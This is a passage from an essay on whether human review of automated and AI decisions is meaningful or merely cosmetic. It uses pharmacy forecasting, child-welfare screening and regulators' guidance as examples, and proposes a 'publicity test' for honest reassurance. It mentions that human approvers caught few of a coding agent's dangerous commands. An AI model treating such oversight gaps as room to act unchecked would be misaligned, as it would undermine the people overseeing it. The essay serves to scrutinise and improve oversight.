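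The charge is about a misleading appearance, which raises the question of what is wrong with it if nobody is worse off. *Strange Loops*, by Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, asks whether it matters if humans only appear to be in the loop. Green borrows their term "skeuomorphic humanity" for superficial oversight that gives the impression of a human decision. A skeuomorph is an object that imitates an older one, like an electric candle with plastic wax running down the side. The candle's owner knows it is electric, but someone who wrongly believes that an official has read their appeal may decide not to take it further.

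### What an imperfect promise can still do

Defenders of the promise can say that it preserves the authority to stop the system. A reviewer who usually approves everything can still refuse an order for 60,000 vials. If the hospital group abolishes her post, it may need new software and new contracts before anyone can refuse an order again. This is a good reason to keep someone who can halt the system, but it doesn't justify requiring human approval at every step, because a manager on the loop with a switch and a clear right to use it can also halt the system.

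A promise of human review also gives people a standard to enforce. Without it, a patient or an inspector would have no grounds to demand the reviewer's caseload, training and record of overrides. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns that simply adding a human doesn't ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be a way to deflect accountability. Britain's data protection regulator has said that a decision still counts as solely automated if a human has only "rubber-stamped" it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), is more practical and offers organisations tools for working out when human intervention could be meaningful.

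Green replies that none of the policies in the survey defined "meaningful" oversight. They tend to require that reviewers be able to override the system, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Court reviewers can already override scores, often with bad results, and the other two conditions are hard to meet. Some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that the decision is effectively automated. A pharmacist who accepts 98 forecasts out of 100 might then overturn a few correct ones to look independent. A standard based on how many planted errors she catches and how many correct forecasts she leaves alone would avoid this.

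The most appealing defence is that promising human review shows respect. People can expect someone to spend time on their case, which may matter to them even if the result is the same. But the promise is respectful only if it is true. A rejected applicant who learns that the "personal review" took three seconds has more reason to feel insulted than one who was told from the start that a computer would decide.

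### The publicity test

One test of whether reassurance is honest is whether people would still feel reassured if they knew how well the reviewers perform. A developer might truthfully say that a person approves each command its coding agent runs. That would probably reassure fewer customers if the developer added that people in that role stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands in a large trial.

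The Allegheny County hotline would do better. The county could tell families that its workers can look beyond the risk score and followed it less often when it was faulty. Some families would still object to the tool, but they would have an accurate reason to think that the workers add something.

Dietvorst and colleagues gave their participants a small amount of control over a model's output. Participants knew how inaccurate the model was and exactly how little they could change, and most of them still chose to use it. Small amounts of control can therefore comfort people without misleading them. However, these participants had the control themselves and could see how they were using it, whereas a patient can't see what the pharmacist does.

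An organisation could run the publicity test as an experiment with three randomly assigned groups. It would tell the first group only that a person reviews each decision. It would also tell the second group how many errors the AI makes alone and how many remain after review. It would tell the third group that the AI decides alone and how many errors it makes. If the first group is much more comfortable than the second, part of its comfort depends on not knowing the figures. If the second group is no more comfortable than the third, the reviewer does not reassure people who know the figures.

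People can misread such figures, so the second group needs both error rates, not just the share of errors that reviewers catch. A reviewer who catches only one error in seven may still be worth having if the errors are deadly and nothing else would catch them. Some details should also stay private. A bank could publish the overall rate, but publishing which frauds its reviewers miss would help criminals.

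A system that passes the test may still be unsafe, since well-informed people can be too trusting. If the system fails, the organisation can keep its reviewers and either give them fewer cases and more time or change what it tells people.

The hospital group might say that an AI system forecasts its orders, that a pharmacist reads any order above 5,000 vials, and that the antibiotic ran out twice last year. It could also give the phone number of someone with the authority to send more of the drug. If the people in the interviews are typical, that phone number may reassure patients more than a signature they never see.
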